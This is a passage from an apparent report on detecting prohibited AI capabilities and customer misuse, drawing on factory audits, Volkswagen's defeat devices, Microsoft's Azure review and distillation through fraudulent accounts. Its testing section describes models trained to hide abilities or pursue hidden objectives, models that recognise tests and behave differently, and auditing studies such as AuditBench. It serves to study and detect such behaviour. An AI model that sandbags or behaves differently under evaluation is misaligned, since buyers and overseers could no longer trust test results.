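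US customs has run its own tests on a smaller scale. According to documents that Reuters obtained in 2023, 13 of 86 results, or 15%, were consistent with Xinjiang cotton.

Neither set was a random sample of American imports, and the two companies sell the tests, so they gain if brands worry about their cotton. Some of the positives could also be false alarms. If the test wrongly flagged 5% of clean products, about 35 of the 822 would be false alarms, which would not explain most of the 156 positives. The test can also miss Xinjiang cotton in blends, because a little of it mixed with a lot from elsewhere may not shift the proportions enough to detect.

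Even a perfect test would show only where the cotton grew, not who picked it or under what conditions. That is enough under American law, which presumes forced labour based on the cotton's origin. Whether a laboratory test for a forbidden base model is enough would likewise depend on the contract. A match proves a breach if the contract bans the model itself, but if it bans only models trained on unlawfully collected data, the buyer must also show that the model was trained on such data.

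### Programmes that found more

Auditors can find much more when they have more time. An audit expert told Human Rights Watch that an investigation of one Asian manufacturer, which took 100 staff days and included interviews away from the factories, uncovered several thousand undocumented or irregular workers. He called such investigations rare and said companies commission them when a scandal reaches the front pages or the United States threatens an import ban.

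Making audits unannounced seems to help less by itself. In the data that Short and colleagues analysed, unannounced audits recorded on average only about 0.2 more violations than announced ones, a difference that could be due to chance. An unannounced auditor may still have only a day and interview workers where their supervisors can see them. In a 2020 survey of 250 fashion brands, just 10% reported that their audits included interviews away from the factory.

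The best-known alternative is the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, a binding contract between trade unions and more than 200 brands. It followed the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which killed more than 1,100 workers. Auditors had visited factories in the building before it collapsed. The Accord's engineers inspected 1,106 factories in the first round and found more than 80,000 safety hazards. At 17 factories, they judged the structure so weak that work had to stop.

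The Accord published its inspection results, and brands had to stop buying from factories that refused repairs. Unions could also take brands to arbitration, and one brand paid $2.3 million to settle such a case. But structural damage is easier to find than coercion, and workers can be coached on what to tell inspectors, so the Accord's success with buildings doesn't show that the same inspectors would have found harassment.

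For harassment, the better example is an agreement covering clothing factories in Dindigul, in southern India. A women-led union, the manufacturer and several brands reached it in 2022 after a supervisor murdered a young worker. The union trains workers on the factory floor to spot abuse and pass on complaints, and the brands must penalise the manufacturer if it breaks the agreement. In the first year, workers raised 185 grievances, and the parties resolved 98%.

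Complaint counts don't measure the share of abuses detected, because a factory with no complaints may have no abuse or may have workers who are afraid to complain. But people who work in a factory every day see things that a visiting auditor misses. The Cornell team also reports that compliance with labour laws rises significantly where workers can bargain with managers. Even so, companies typically spend up to 80% of their ethical-sourcing budgets on auditing, according to an estimate Coca cites.

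An AI company that buys labelled images could pay for a complaint line in the labellers' languages, run by an organisation that the labelling firm did not choose and cannot dismiss. Labellers know their pay and hours, and may notice when a batch of photographs seems to come from a private account. They would use the line only if the contract protected them from being fired for complaining, and if they expected the buyer to demand improvements before switching to another firm.

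## Testing AI products for hidden capabilities

A factory worker can tell an auditor about a locked fire exit, but an AI product may have an ability that even honest staff cannot report because nobody at the vendor has noticed it.

Suppose a supermarket chain buys a camera system that measures the queues at its tills. The contract forbids any system that can infer employees' emotions or sort people by ethnicity. The product could breach the contract in four ways:

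- Unknown capability. The vendor used a general-purpose model that can interpret pictures. The model will judge whether a cashier looks angry if someone types the question, but the vendor has never tried it.
- Undisclosed capability. The vendor knows that the model can do this, but the buyer asked only about face recognition.
- Switched-off function. Every copy of the software contains an emotion module, which a licence key activates.
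- Concealed capability. The vendor denies that the function exists, or the model itself performs worse in tests than it could.

A questionnaire works well for undisclosed capabilities, because an honest vendor will usually answer a direct question. For switched-off functions, the answer depends on how the question is worded. A vendor can truthfully deny that its product "offers" emotion analysis if nobody in the buyer's country has a licence for it. If the buyer instead asked for a list of every function in the delivered software, including disabled and unlicensed ones, the vendor would have to disclose emotion analysis or lie.

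For unknown and concealed capabilities, a questionnaire achieves almost nothing. The ignorant vendor and the lying one both answer no.

### Functions left in the software

Manuals and developer kits sometimes reveal functions that a vendor denies selling. In November 2020 a security engineer, Serge Bazanski, examined code that the Chinese camera maker Dahua had put online for software developers. According to the South China Morning Post, the code had a field for ethnicity, and Uyghur was the only ethnicity listed. Dahua replied that it "does not sell products that feature [an] ethnicity-focused recognition function".

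Three months later the Los Angeles Times (2021) described a Dahua user guide for police customers, which the surveillance research firm IPVM had supplied. According to the guide, the software could detect people's race and alert police when it identified Uyghurs. Biometric Update's *Investigation reveals Dahua biometric systems sent ethnicity warnings to Chinese police* reports both this evidence and the company's earlier denial.

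Dahua also had American customers at the time, including Amazon and public bodies with 80 contracts in California alone. The evidence concerned software for the Chinese police and doesn't show that the American equipment had the same function. But a Californian buyer could have read the developer kit for free, then asked Dahua to show that the version on offer lacked the function.

Hikvision, another Chinese camera maker, announced in July 2022 that it had stopped fitting cameras with software that identifies ethnic minorities. Five months later a Chinese county awarded a $6 million contract for Hikvision technology that specified Uyghur detection, according to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips*. Rollet and Kashga (*China*) reported in October 2023 that a guide on the company's website still listed an "ethnic minority"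 analysis. Hikvision deleted the entry when IPVM asked about it.

A contract specification shows what the county ordered, which may differ from what Hikvision delivered, and a guide can still list a function after the company has removed it. Hikvision's denial is also weak evidence. IPVM notes that the company gave the Danish newspaper *Politiken* no proof that it had removed minority recognition. An engineer could settle the matter for a particular product by installing it and trying to call the function.

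A buyer may know about a function that its regulator doesn't. French police had used BriefCam, an Israeli video analysis program that includes facial recognition, since 2015. The investigative outlet Disclose made this public on 14 November 2023, according to *Usage de logiciels d'analyse vidéo par les services de la police* (Cornet and Baudry, 2024). The French data protection authority, CNIL (2024), sent the interior ministry a questionnaire on 6 December, waited 15 weeks for the reply, and then inspected on site. According to the French MP Saintoul (2024), a report by government inspectors confirmed that police had used the program outside the legal framework for eight years, and that its facial recognition function was now off.

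A group of municipalities in Normandy bought the BriefCam software. In November 2023 a court ordered the group to delete the data it had collected with the software, and the group then hired an outside firm to examine the software, as CNPP's *Rapport d'expertise technique* records. The group could have commissioned the same examination before buying the software.

Switching a function off offers limited protection because anyone with the administrator's password or the right licence may be able to switch it back on. A buyer that wants the function removed should ask for a version without it and check again after each update.

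General-purpose models raise a similar problem, since the vendor can't simply delete one ability and leave the rest. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two products are "the same underlying model". Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cyber security, while organisations can apply for approval to use Mythos. If Fable refuses a buyer's dangerous biology questions, the buyer has tested the safeguards, not the model's knowledge. Anthropic discloses that the products share a model, but a smaller vendor could put a filter on a powerful model and describe the product as incapable.

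The contract therefore has to specify whether it forbids an ability or an output. Fable would violate a ban on models with advanced knowledge of biology, but could comply with a ban on products that give dangerous answers.

### Why one model can get very different scores

To find an unknown capability, a tester has to get the model to use it, a process researchers call elicitation. The result depends on the prompt, the tools the model can use, any extra training, and how much time the tester spends.

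Changing the prompt requires the fewest resources of any approach. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compared several ways of asking models to solve maths problems. On a sample of 100 problems, an elaborate set of rules raised GPT-4o's score from 88% to 97%. The newer GPT-5 scored 97% with or without the rules, and 99% with a simple instruction to reason in steps. GPT-5 scored so high without the rules that no prompt could have helped much, but the comparison suggests that testers should not rely on the prompt that worked best on an earlier model.

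Tools can make a much bigger difference. Developers often run a model inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools such as web search and organises its work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on 139 tasks that required searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. One scaffold let the model alternate between thinking and acting. Another made it write a complete plan before it started. A more elaborate one gave the model separate roles for planning the work, doing it and rating the progress.

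On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 percentage points across three scaffolds. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain part of the gap. GPT-5.5's score on the same tasks varied by 6 points.

Among Anthropic's three models, the most capable, Opus, gained the most from the structured scaffolds on the harder tasks, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. Buyers therefore can't assume that elicitation will matter less as models improve.

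Starace cites an older result in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested on fixing real software bugs, scored 33% with limited elicitation and 62.2% with more thorough elicitation. If a contract excluded any product that scored above 50%, the same model would pass or fail depending on how thorough the tester was.

For this reason, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, treats its own published results as reasonable lower bounds. In one study it spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the scaffolds for two models, and less time on the others. A buyer that gives a consultant two days to test a product should expect to find less than METR would.

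Results of safety tests may vary less between set-ups than results of ability tests. Starace mentions a large study of six leading models in which the scaffold had little effect on safety scores, provided the question format stayed the same. A buyer testing whether a chatbot refuses certain requests may therefore need fewer set-ups than one testing the limits of what it can do.

Extra training can bring out abilities that prompts don't. Taylor and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to hide abilities, and training on one correct worked example restored each model to full performance. But training sometimes also raised the scores of models that hadn't been trained to hide anything. A higher score after training therefore shows that the ability is easy to bring out, but not that anyone was hiding it.

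That distinction may not matter to a buyer who only cares what the product could do. If customers can train the product themselves, one of them could unlock the ability the same way the tester did. Otherwise, ordinary users may never be able to reach it.

Too much elicitation can also make a test result misleading as legal evidence. If a tester has to retrain an image generator before it produces an intimate image, for example, that may be a significant technical modification, so the result may not show that the provider broke the EU's new ban. The tester should record exactly what they did to get each result, so that a lawyer can judge whether it is evidence of a breach.

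### Whether biology tests would give warning

Developers test their most capable models for dangerous knowledge of biology before release, and missing an ability in this area could be disastrous. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2, in which participants used the model on two research scenarios, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare earths.

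More than four-fifths of the participants in each scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached Anthropic's higher threshold for biological risk.

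Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews such reports in detail, agrees with the decision but doubts the method. Someone may eventually find a way around the model's remaining weaknesses and suddenly make it much more capable, and Mowshowitz is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". He also wants Anthropic to explain what score would have crossed the threshold.

This is a judgement, not a measured failure rate, but the scaffold results support it. If a different scaffold with somewhat different tools can add as much as 28 points to a model's score, someone could find a better combination months after testing ends. Anthropic's participants also reported significant problems with the product and its tools, so their results may understate what the model could do with better ones.

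A buyer should treat a test that finds no hidden capabilities as evidence only about the version and tools used in the test. It is reasonable to repeat the test when the vendor changes the model or when outsiders publish a much better way of using the existing one.

### How Volkswagen passed its tests

Repeating a test does not help if the product behaves differently whenever it is being tested. In the United States, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars that did this, from model years 2009 to 2016.

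Before a manufacturer can sell a car in the United States, it needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to EPA's *United States' Amended Complaint* (2016), the manufacturer had to confirm on each application that the cars contained no defeat devices, which are parts or programs that weaken pollution controls in normal driving. When officials asked Volkswagen about its engine software in 2007, the company gave a presentation that left out the forbidden function, then sent a letter stating that it had disclosed everything relevant and that none of it was a defeat device.

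The EPA itself tested some of Volkswagen's cars in 2008, and more as new models appeared, and they passed. The cars' software used signals such as speed, steering and air pressure to recognise the standard laboratory test, and turned on the full pollution controls only during the test. The laboratory's instruments were accurate, but the test could not detect this violation, however many times it was repeated.

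Road tests exposed Volkswagen's cheating, although nobody was looking for it. Nieuwenhuis's *How a U.S. Clean Air NGO Caught Volkswagen Cheating* recounts that the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show that modern diesels were clean. The council hired engineers at West Virginia University, who fitted portable instruments to two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them in ordinary traffic. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times. Similar cars passed the official test in California's laboratory.

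The project was cheap, with an award of about $69,000, according to a presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), who worked on it. Volkswagen later agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

The road results were a strong warning but did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated. The company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It recalled cars for a software update, which in some of them also made the software better at recognising a test. California's regulators then tested the cars on the road and in the laboratory, and found that they still behaved differently in the two settings. Volkswagen admitted that it had cheated on 3 September 2015, 17 months after the engineers first presented their results.

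In January 2015 California's regulators also used their leverage over Volkswagen, refusing to approve the next year's larger diesels until the company could show that the cars did not have the same problem. Volkswagen's engineers and managers responded with road results from only the newest model, because those looked better. AI buyers should therefore choose which version of a product to test rather than accept the one the vendor offers.

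After Volkswagen's admission, the EPA added checks for defeat devices to its testing, according to its page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. A buyer of AI can do something similar by comparing a product's results on a published test with its behaviour on realistic requests sent through an ordinary customer account. A large difference would justify further investigation, though it might have an innocent cause. The vendor may have tuned the product on the published questions, or the realistic requests may be harder.

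Unlike Volkswagen's cars, an AI product might behave differently under test without anyone having programmed it to. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it.

### Searching models with planted behaviours

In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, as Sheshadri and colleagues report. The fourth was the only team without access to the model's weights or training data. This suggests that such access helps a lot, but four teams and one model are too few to establish a detection rate.

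AuditBench allows a broader comparison, with 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The table groups the tools by the access they need.

| Access | What the agent could do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Send messages and set general instructions | 35.5% |
| Control over the model's raw text | Write the start of the model's reply, or make it continue text outside the chat format | 34.5–35.0% |
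| The same control, plus a helper model | Try many varied openings that another AI model had written | 51.6–58.0% |
| The weights | Read or alter the model's internal calculations | 22.3% with the worst tool, below 51.6% with every tool |

The agent benefited from control over the raw text only when a helper did much of the work. Without help, it did not use one of these tools in two-thirds of the runs where that tool was available. Greater access is therefore worthwhile only if the auditor knows how to use it.

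The tools that needed access to the weights raised the agent's average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made the agent slightly worse on the models with the strongest concealment training. One tool, intended to make models more honest, caused some of them to produce false confessions, which the agent wasted time investigating.

These results seem to conflict with those of Anthropic's four teams, but the investigators were different. The human teams had the time and skill to make sense of noisy evidence, while AuditBench's agent ran on a small model. The comparison shows which tools helped that agent. A stronger investigator might learn more from the weights.

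Detection also depended on the type of behaviour. With ordinary chat, the agent discovered a model's strong concern for animals in 60 of 64 attempts, but found a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17. Some models always gave positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, which the agent rarely noticed in conversation. When a tool made these models write the user's side of a conversation, they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models with weaker concealment training.

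A buyer could miss this kind of behaviour if its testers always use the same account and ask similar questions. For example, if a recruitment tool treats applicants from one country differently, the testers have to submit applications from that country to find out.

AuditBench probably overstates how useful such an investigation would be to a buyer. It counted an investigation as a success if one of ten guesses was right, but a buyer wouldn't know which of the ten to believe. The models also had narrow, deliberately planted behaviours, which may be easier to find than ones that develop by accident. And most of these behaviours are habits rather than the kind of abilities that many prohibitions concern.

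Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran an exercise in which investigators examined five models, two of which were hiding abilities. In the first round, the investigators could question the models and inspect their internal calculations, but not train them. After up to 160 hours of combined work, they had judged only one model correctly. They missed one of the two that were hiding abilities and wrongly flagged all three that were not.

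In the second round, the investigators had up to 80 more hours and could train the models. They found the one they had missed but still misjudged three of the five. To confuse the investigators, the opposing team had given the models without hidden abilities odd behaviors, such as using double negatives. Most vendors would not do that, but ordinary products have plenty of odd behaviors anyway. An earlier trial with simpler models went better, although the investigators missed one model with a hidden ability.

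### Testing outputs, inspecting weights or trusting an evaluator

Testing outputs is the cheapest option and usually needs only a customer account. If a product misbehaves on a share p of requests, and a tester sends n independent requests, then:

chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a product misbehaves on one request in 1,000, a test with 200 requests has an 18% chance of revealing the misbehavior, and a test with 3,000 has a 95% chance. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so 3,000 exchanges with 500 tokens each way would cost $72. Checking the answers would cost more, particularly if experts have to read them.

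The formula holds only if the requests resemble those that trigger the behaviour. If only requests in Welsh trigger it, a million requests in English will not reveal it. A clean result is therefore good evidence about the uses the buyer tested but weak evidence about the rest.

The AuditBench figures give a rough idea of how much a clean search lowers the chance that a vendor is concealing something. If 5% of vendors are hiding something and the search raises no false alarms, about 3.3% of those that pass a search using ordinary chat would still be hiding something, compared with 2.2% for the best outside tool. The figure would be 3.9% if violators were as well hidden as AuditBench's hardest models, where searches succeeded 22% of the time on average.

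Inspecting the weights costs more and usually requires the vendor to admit an independent laboratory, as a test of the base model's identity may also do. Its main benefit is that the laboratory could train a copy of the model, which was the most effective method in the British exercise. A score that stays low even after training on correct examples is much better evidence that the product lacks the ability than any number of failed prompts. It is still not conclusive, because Taylor and colleagues warn that their models may have been easier to unlock than models that hide abilities for other reasons.

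The buyer could instead rely on a public evaluator. METR and the UK AI Security Institute both tested Mythos 5.2, and buyers can read about their results for free. These organisations have more expertise than almost any buyer, but they choose which models and risks to examine, and a buyer can't normally ask them to check whether a camera system infers emotions. They also test the developer's model, while the buyer receives a vendor's product, with its own instructions, tools and perhaps extra training. A clean result is therefore most useful for serious dangers that come from the base model, such as help with biological weapons, and much less useful for abilities the vendor has added.

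Buyers of an important product would do well to search the manuals and installed software for forbidden functions first, then test realistic requests with several prompts and tools, and pay for an inspection of the weights only if the remaining risk justifies it. The British investigators had up to 240 hours for five models, or 48 hours each. At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, a 48-hour investigation would cost $7,200. Buyers of the same product can share that cost, so 20 city councils using the same chatbot would pay $360 each.

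## Detecting prohibited uses by customers

Even thorough laboratory testing of a product may not reveal what the vendor's customers do with it. The same speech-recognition model can transcribe lectures for deaf students or phone calls for a secret police force. Distinguishing between these uses requires evidence of what customers do with the model, and how much of that evidence a vendor has depends mainly on where its product runs.

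### What a vendor can see

The vendor in this table sells a speech-recognition model, and its terms forbid mass surveillance. The entries describe typical arrangements, which individual contracts can widen or narrow.

| Where the model runs | What the vendor can see | Misuse it could notice | Misuse it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own service | Accounts, payments, requests and answers, unless it has promised not to read them | A customer that uploads thousands of strangers' phone calls | The same calls, spread over hundreds of accounts |
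| Another company's cloud | Total usage, and whatever the cloud company agrees to pass on | A sudden jump in transcription | Who the customer is and whose calls it transcribes |
| A reseller's service | The reseller's account, with all its customers' requests mixed together | A batch of suspicious recordings | Which of the reseller's customers sent them |
| The customer's own machines | The licence, invoices and requests for technical help | A licence sold to a spy agency | Anything the agency does after installation |
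| Anywhere, from downloadable weights | Little more than the number of downloads | A use that someone describes in public | Almost everything else |

A vendor can require resellers to identify their customers, but some resellers are dishonest enough to serve a different model from the one they advertise, so their customer lists deserve little trust. A vendor can also build usage reporting into the software it installs on a customer's machines, though a military customer is likely to refuse this.

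A vendor that reports finding no misuse should also state how much of its business it could observe. If 40% of violators use the vendor's own service, where monitoring catches half of them, and the rest use copies of its system that it can't monitor, the vendor detects 20% of violators. That share will be lower if more violators choose the copies to avoid monitoring.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

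A vendor may know very little about a customer it has promised not to watch, even when that customer uses the vendor's own service. Israel's defence ministry is a customer of Azure, the cloud service through which Microsoft rents out computing power and storage.

On 15 May, Microsoft (2025) announced the results of an internal review and of fact-finding by an outside firm. The reviewers, who interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in the war in Gaza, or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms of service. Microsoft added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

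Nearly three months earlier, according to Fortune, the Associated Press had already reported that the Israeli military used Azure to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance.

On 6 August the *Guardian* and its partners +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit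 had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza.

Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military denied working with Microsoft on storing or processing data.

Nine days later Microsoft ordered a second review, from the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence for parts of the *Guardian*'s report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry.

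The lawyers worked from Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, without opening the customer's files. They could learn how much storage the ministry used and which AI services it paid for, but not what was in the recordings.

The two reviews addressed different questions, which explains part of the change. In the spring, Microsoft mainly wanted to know whether its technology had helped to harm people in Gaza. In the autumn, it wanted to know whether one unit was storing calls from mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. The answer could be no to the first question and yes to the second without contradiction. But the spring review had also found no breach of the terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance, and the autumn review overturned that broader finding.

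Microsoft presumably had many of the same business records in May, but it didn't have a specific claim to check them against until August. A film archive might need thousands of terabytes of storage, so a bill for that much is not suspicious by itself. It is more significant if the customer is an eavesdropping agency that also buys transcription and translation.

Employee interviews were a weak source because some employees may have had reasons to say little. One intelligence source told +972 that Unit 8200 never formally explained the project to managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, but did tell them it had audio files and had run out of space. The source thought the purpose was obvious. Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that senior people at Microsoft worried that some Israeli staff had not been fully open with headquarters.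 Several employees who managed projects with the unit had served in it or were still reservists. Foster Wheeler's compliance staff had a similar problem with the managers who wanted the Brazilian contract.

In June 2026 Microsoft closed the matter. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* leaves the findings unchanged and announces five measures:

- closer review of national-security contracts before signing;
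- a review of how it oversees employees who hold foreign security clearances;
- periodic checks on whether its policies still suit a customer whose work or circumstances have changed;
- more guidance for staff on forbidden uses;
- a new channel through which employees can report concerns, anonymously if they wish.

The reporting channel and the clearance review are the most promising measures for detection, because an employee with a foreign clearance may be barred from telling headquarters what a project is for. None of the measures involves looking at customers' files. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) criticises the summary for leaving open what the military had stored and how it used it. It also notes that the summary omits the departure of the head of Microsoft Israel and several other managers, which Israeli media had linked to an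 internal investigation.

As far as outsiders can tell, cutting off the services did not end the surveillance. Sources told the *Guardian* that Unit 8200 planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud.

*Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), attributes Microsoft's action to outside journalism and the legal review that followed, rather than to whistleblowing or criticism from staff. The journalism and legal review did prompt Microsoft to act, but some of the journalists' sources worked at Microsoft, so people inside the company had relevant information that Microsoft did not obtain or did not understand in its first review.

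### Military use through a contractor

A developer can lose any view of how its model is used when a contractor builds it into a system for the armed forces. The contractor deals with the military, the military controls the logs, and the developer's staff may lack the clearance to read them.

In February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that US forces had used Anthropic's model, Claude, through the contractor Palantir during the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic would not comment on whether anyone had used Claude in a particular operation. Officials quoted in the press said someone at Anthropic had asked Palantir about the raid. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with its partners beyond routine technical matters.

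These accounts do not show how Anthropic learned of the use, whether it knew before the newspapers did, or what Claude's role was. Summarising weather reports for the planners would raise very different questions under Anthropic's usage policy from choosing targets, and an outsider can't judge whether there was a breach without knowing which is closer to what Claude did.

A developer could, for example, ask for a contract that requires the contractor to report each new category of use, such as translation or target selection, without naming operations. An inspector with the right clearance could check a sample of the classified logs and tell the developer only whether the reports were accurate. The military would have to agree, and it has more bargaining power than most customers. If it refuses, the developer must either trust the contractor or decline the sale.

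### Testing whether firms ask for identification

A vendor that can't monitor its customers can still find out who they are. "Know your customer" rules have long required banks and other financial firms to verify their customers' identities and look more closely at risky customers.

*Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, tested these rules on firms that set up shell companies, which have an owner and a bank account but no real business. Criminals use shell companies to hide money. Under international standards, authorities must be able to find out who really owns such a company, so in practice the firm selling it must collect proof of identity.

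The researchers invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted to limit his taxes and liability, asked for confidentiality, and inquired which documents the firm would need. The researchers assigned the emails at random, so any consistent difference in the replies came from what the emails contained. The main versions were:

- a low-risk customer from a country such as Norway or New Zealand;
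- a corruption risk, from a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea, who worked in government procurement;
- a terrorist-financing risk, from a country such as Yemen or Lebanon, who worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia;
- a customer who offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

Overall, in 48% of replies the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for none at all. The table gives the results for the international sample, which included only a few American firms. "Certified" means a notarised or certified copy of a passport or similar document.

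| Customer | No reply | Refused | Wanted certified ID | Wanted weaker ID | Wanted no ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 44.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
| Corruption risk | 53.6% | 8.4% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% |
| Terrorist-financing risk | 58.1% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% |
| Offered extra money | 49.9% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 6.0% |

The firms were no more likely to refuse a suspicious customer than an ordinary one, but they were less likely to reply to suspicious customers, so some may have screened them by ignoring them. Most of the failures to reply had nothing to do with risk. When the researchers sent a harmless inquiry to firms that had never answered, 91% of those outside the American sample did not answer that either.

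If silence and refusal both count as flags, firms flagged 56% of low-risk customers, 62% of corruption risks and 68% of terrorist-financing risks. Screening therefore turned away most customers but did little to separate risky ones from low-risk ones. If 5% of a firm's applicants were corrupt officials, they would still make up 4.3% of those it was willing to serve. If 5% were terrorist financiers, the figure would be 3.7%.

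Findley and colleagues found it worrying that firms asked customers who posed a corruption risk for certified documents less often. Most of that drop came from firms replying to them less often, since about a third of the firms that did reply asked for certified documents in either case. Offering extra money had a clearer effect, lowering the share of replying firms that asked for certified documents from 34% to 28%.

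Reminding firms of the international rule made little difference, so ignorance was probably not the main problem. In a separate American sample, 11.1% of approaches produced an offer without identification, and mentioning the tax authority reduced that share to 7.6%. American firms did badly overall, and only ten of the 1,722 in that sample asked for certified documents.

Firms in tax havens did much better than firms in developed countries. A customer would have had to approach about 25 firms in a tax haven to find one that wanted no identification, but only about eight in a developed country. Firms in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas never offered to skip identification. The researchers credit licensing and regulation of the firms, which many developed countries lacked. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, add that firms in tax havens responded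 to reminders of international law.

Stricter laws since then have not clearly helped. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes a second experiment in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 approaches. This time 10% of firms asked for no identification, up from 8.7%, and 5.6% asked for certified documents, down from 9.7%. The two groups of firms differed, so the decline may not be real, but the results show no sign of progress. Many countries had meanwhile set up public registers in which owners declare themselves without proof, which allowed false entries such as one in the British register for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven.

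The experiment measured whether firms asked for documents, and the researchers stopped before sending any. It therefore can't show how many firms would have spotted a forged passport, or an honest-looking front man with a real one. Firms probably detect determined criminals less often than the results suggest.

A regulator could run the same experiment on AI vendors and resellers. Its staff might pose as 500 customers, some ordinary and some apparently working for a banned company, and record which ones received access. This would cost little and give both a detection rate and a false alarm rate.

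### The 24,000 accounts that reached Claude

In 2026, AI developers reported that identity checks had failed on a large scale. The reports concerned distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers lawfully distill their own models, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using distillation to build a competitor.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a perfect identity check would have stopped every account.

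| Developer | Exchanges | What it wanted | What gave it away, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
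| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data, technical infrastructure, timing that matched its public product plans |

The accounts averaged just under 700 exchanges each. A programmer who sends Claude 30 requests a day would pass that figure in about five working weeks, so someone looking at a single account might not have noticed anything. The requests could also look innocent. One common kind was for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning.

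Anthropic found the pattern by comparing accounts. Hundreds of them sent variations of the same request, tens of thousands of times in total, focusing on the abilities most useful for training a model. Ordinary customers don't usually switch models together, but when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The Chinese developers often reached Claude through resellers that ran large networks of false accounts, some on Anthropic's own service and some on other companies' clouds. One network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. Anthropic has since tightened its checks on education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which false customers had exploited most often.

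Some of the evidence came from vendors' carelessness. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of false accounts but left traces of its senior staff in the requests, much as Cursor left Kimi's name in its traffic. Anthropic's figures cover only the campaigns it found, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate. Anthropic could estimate one by paying outside engineers to distil Claude secretly through purchased accounts, then counting how many of those accounts its monitors closed.

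Commercial incentives are another reason to expect developers to detect distillation better than other prohibited uses. Distillation harms the developer by helping its rivals, while a customer that uses Claude to infer its employees' emotions harms other people and keeps paying the developer.

### The American advisory and the Chinese reply

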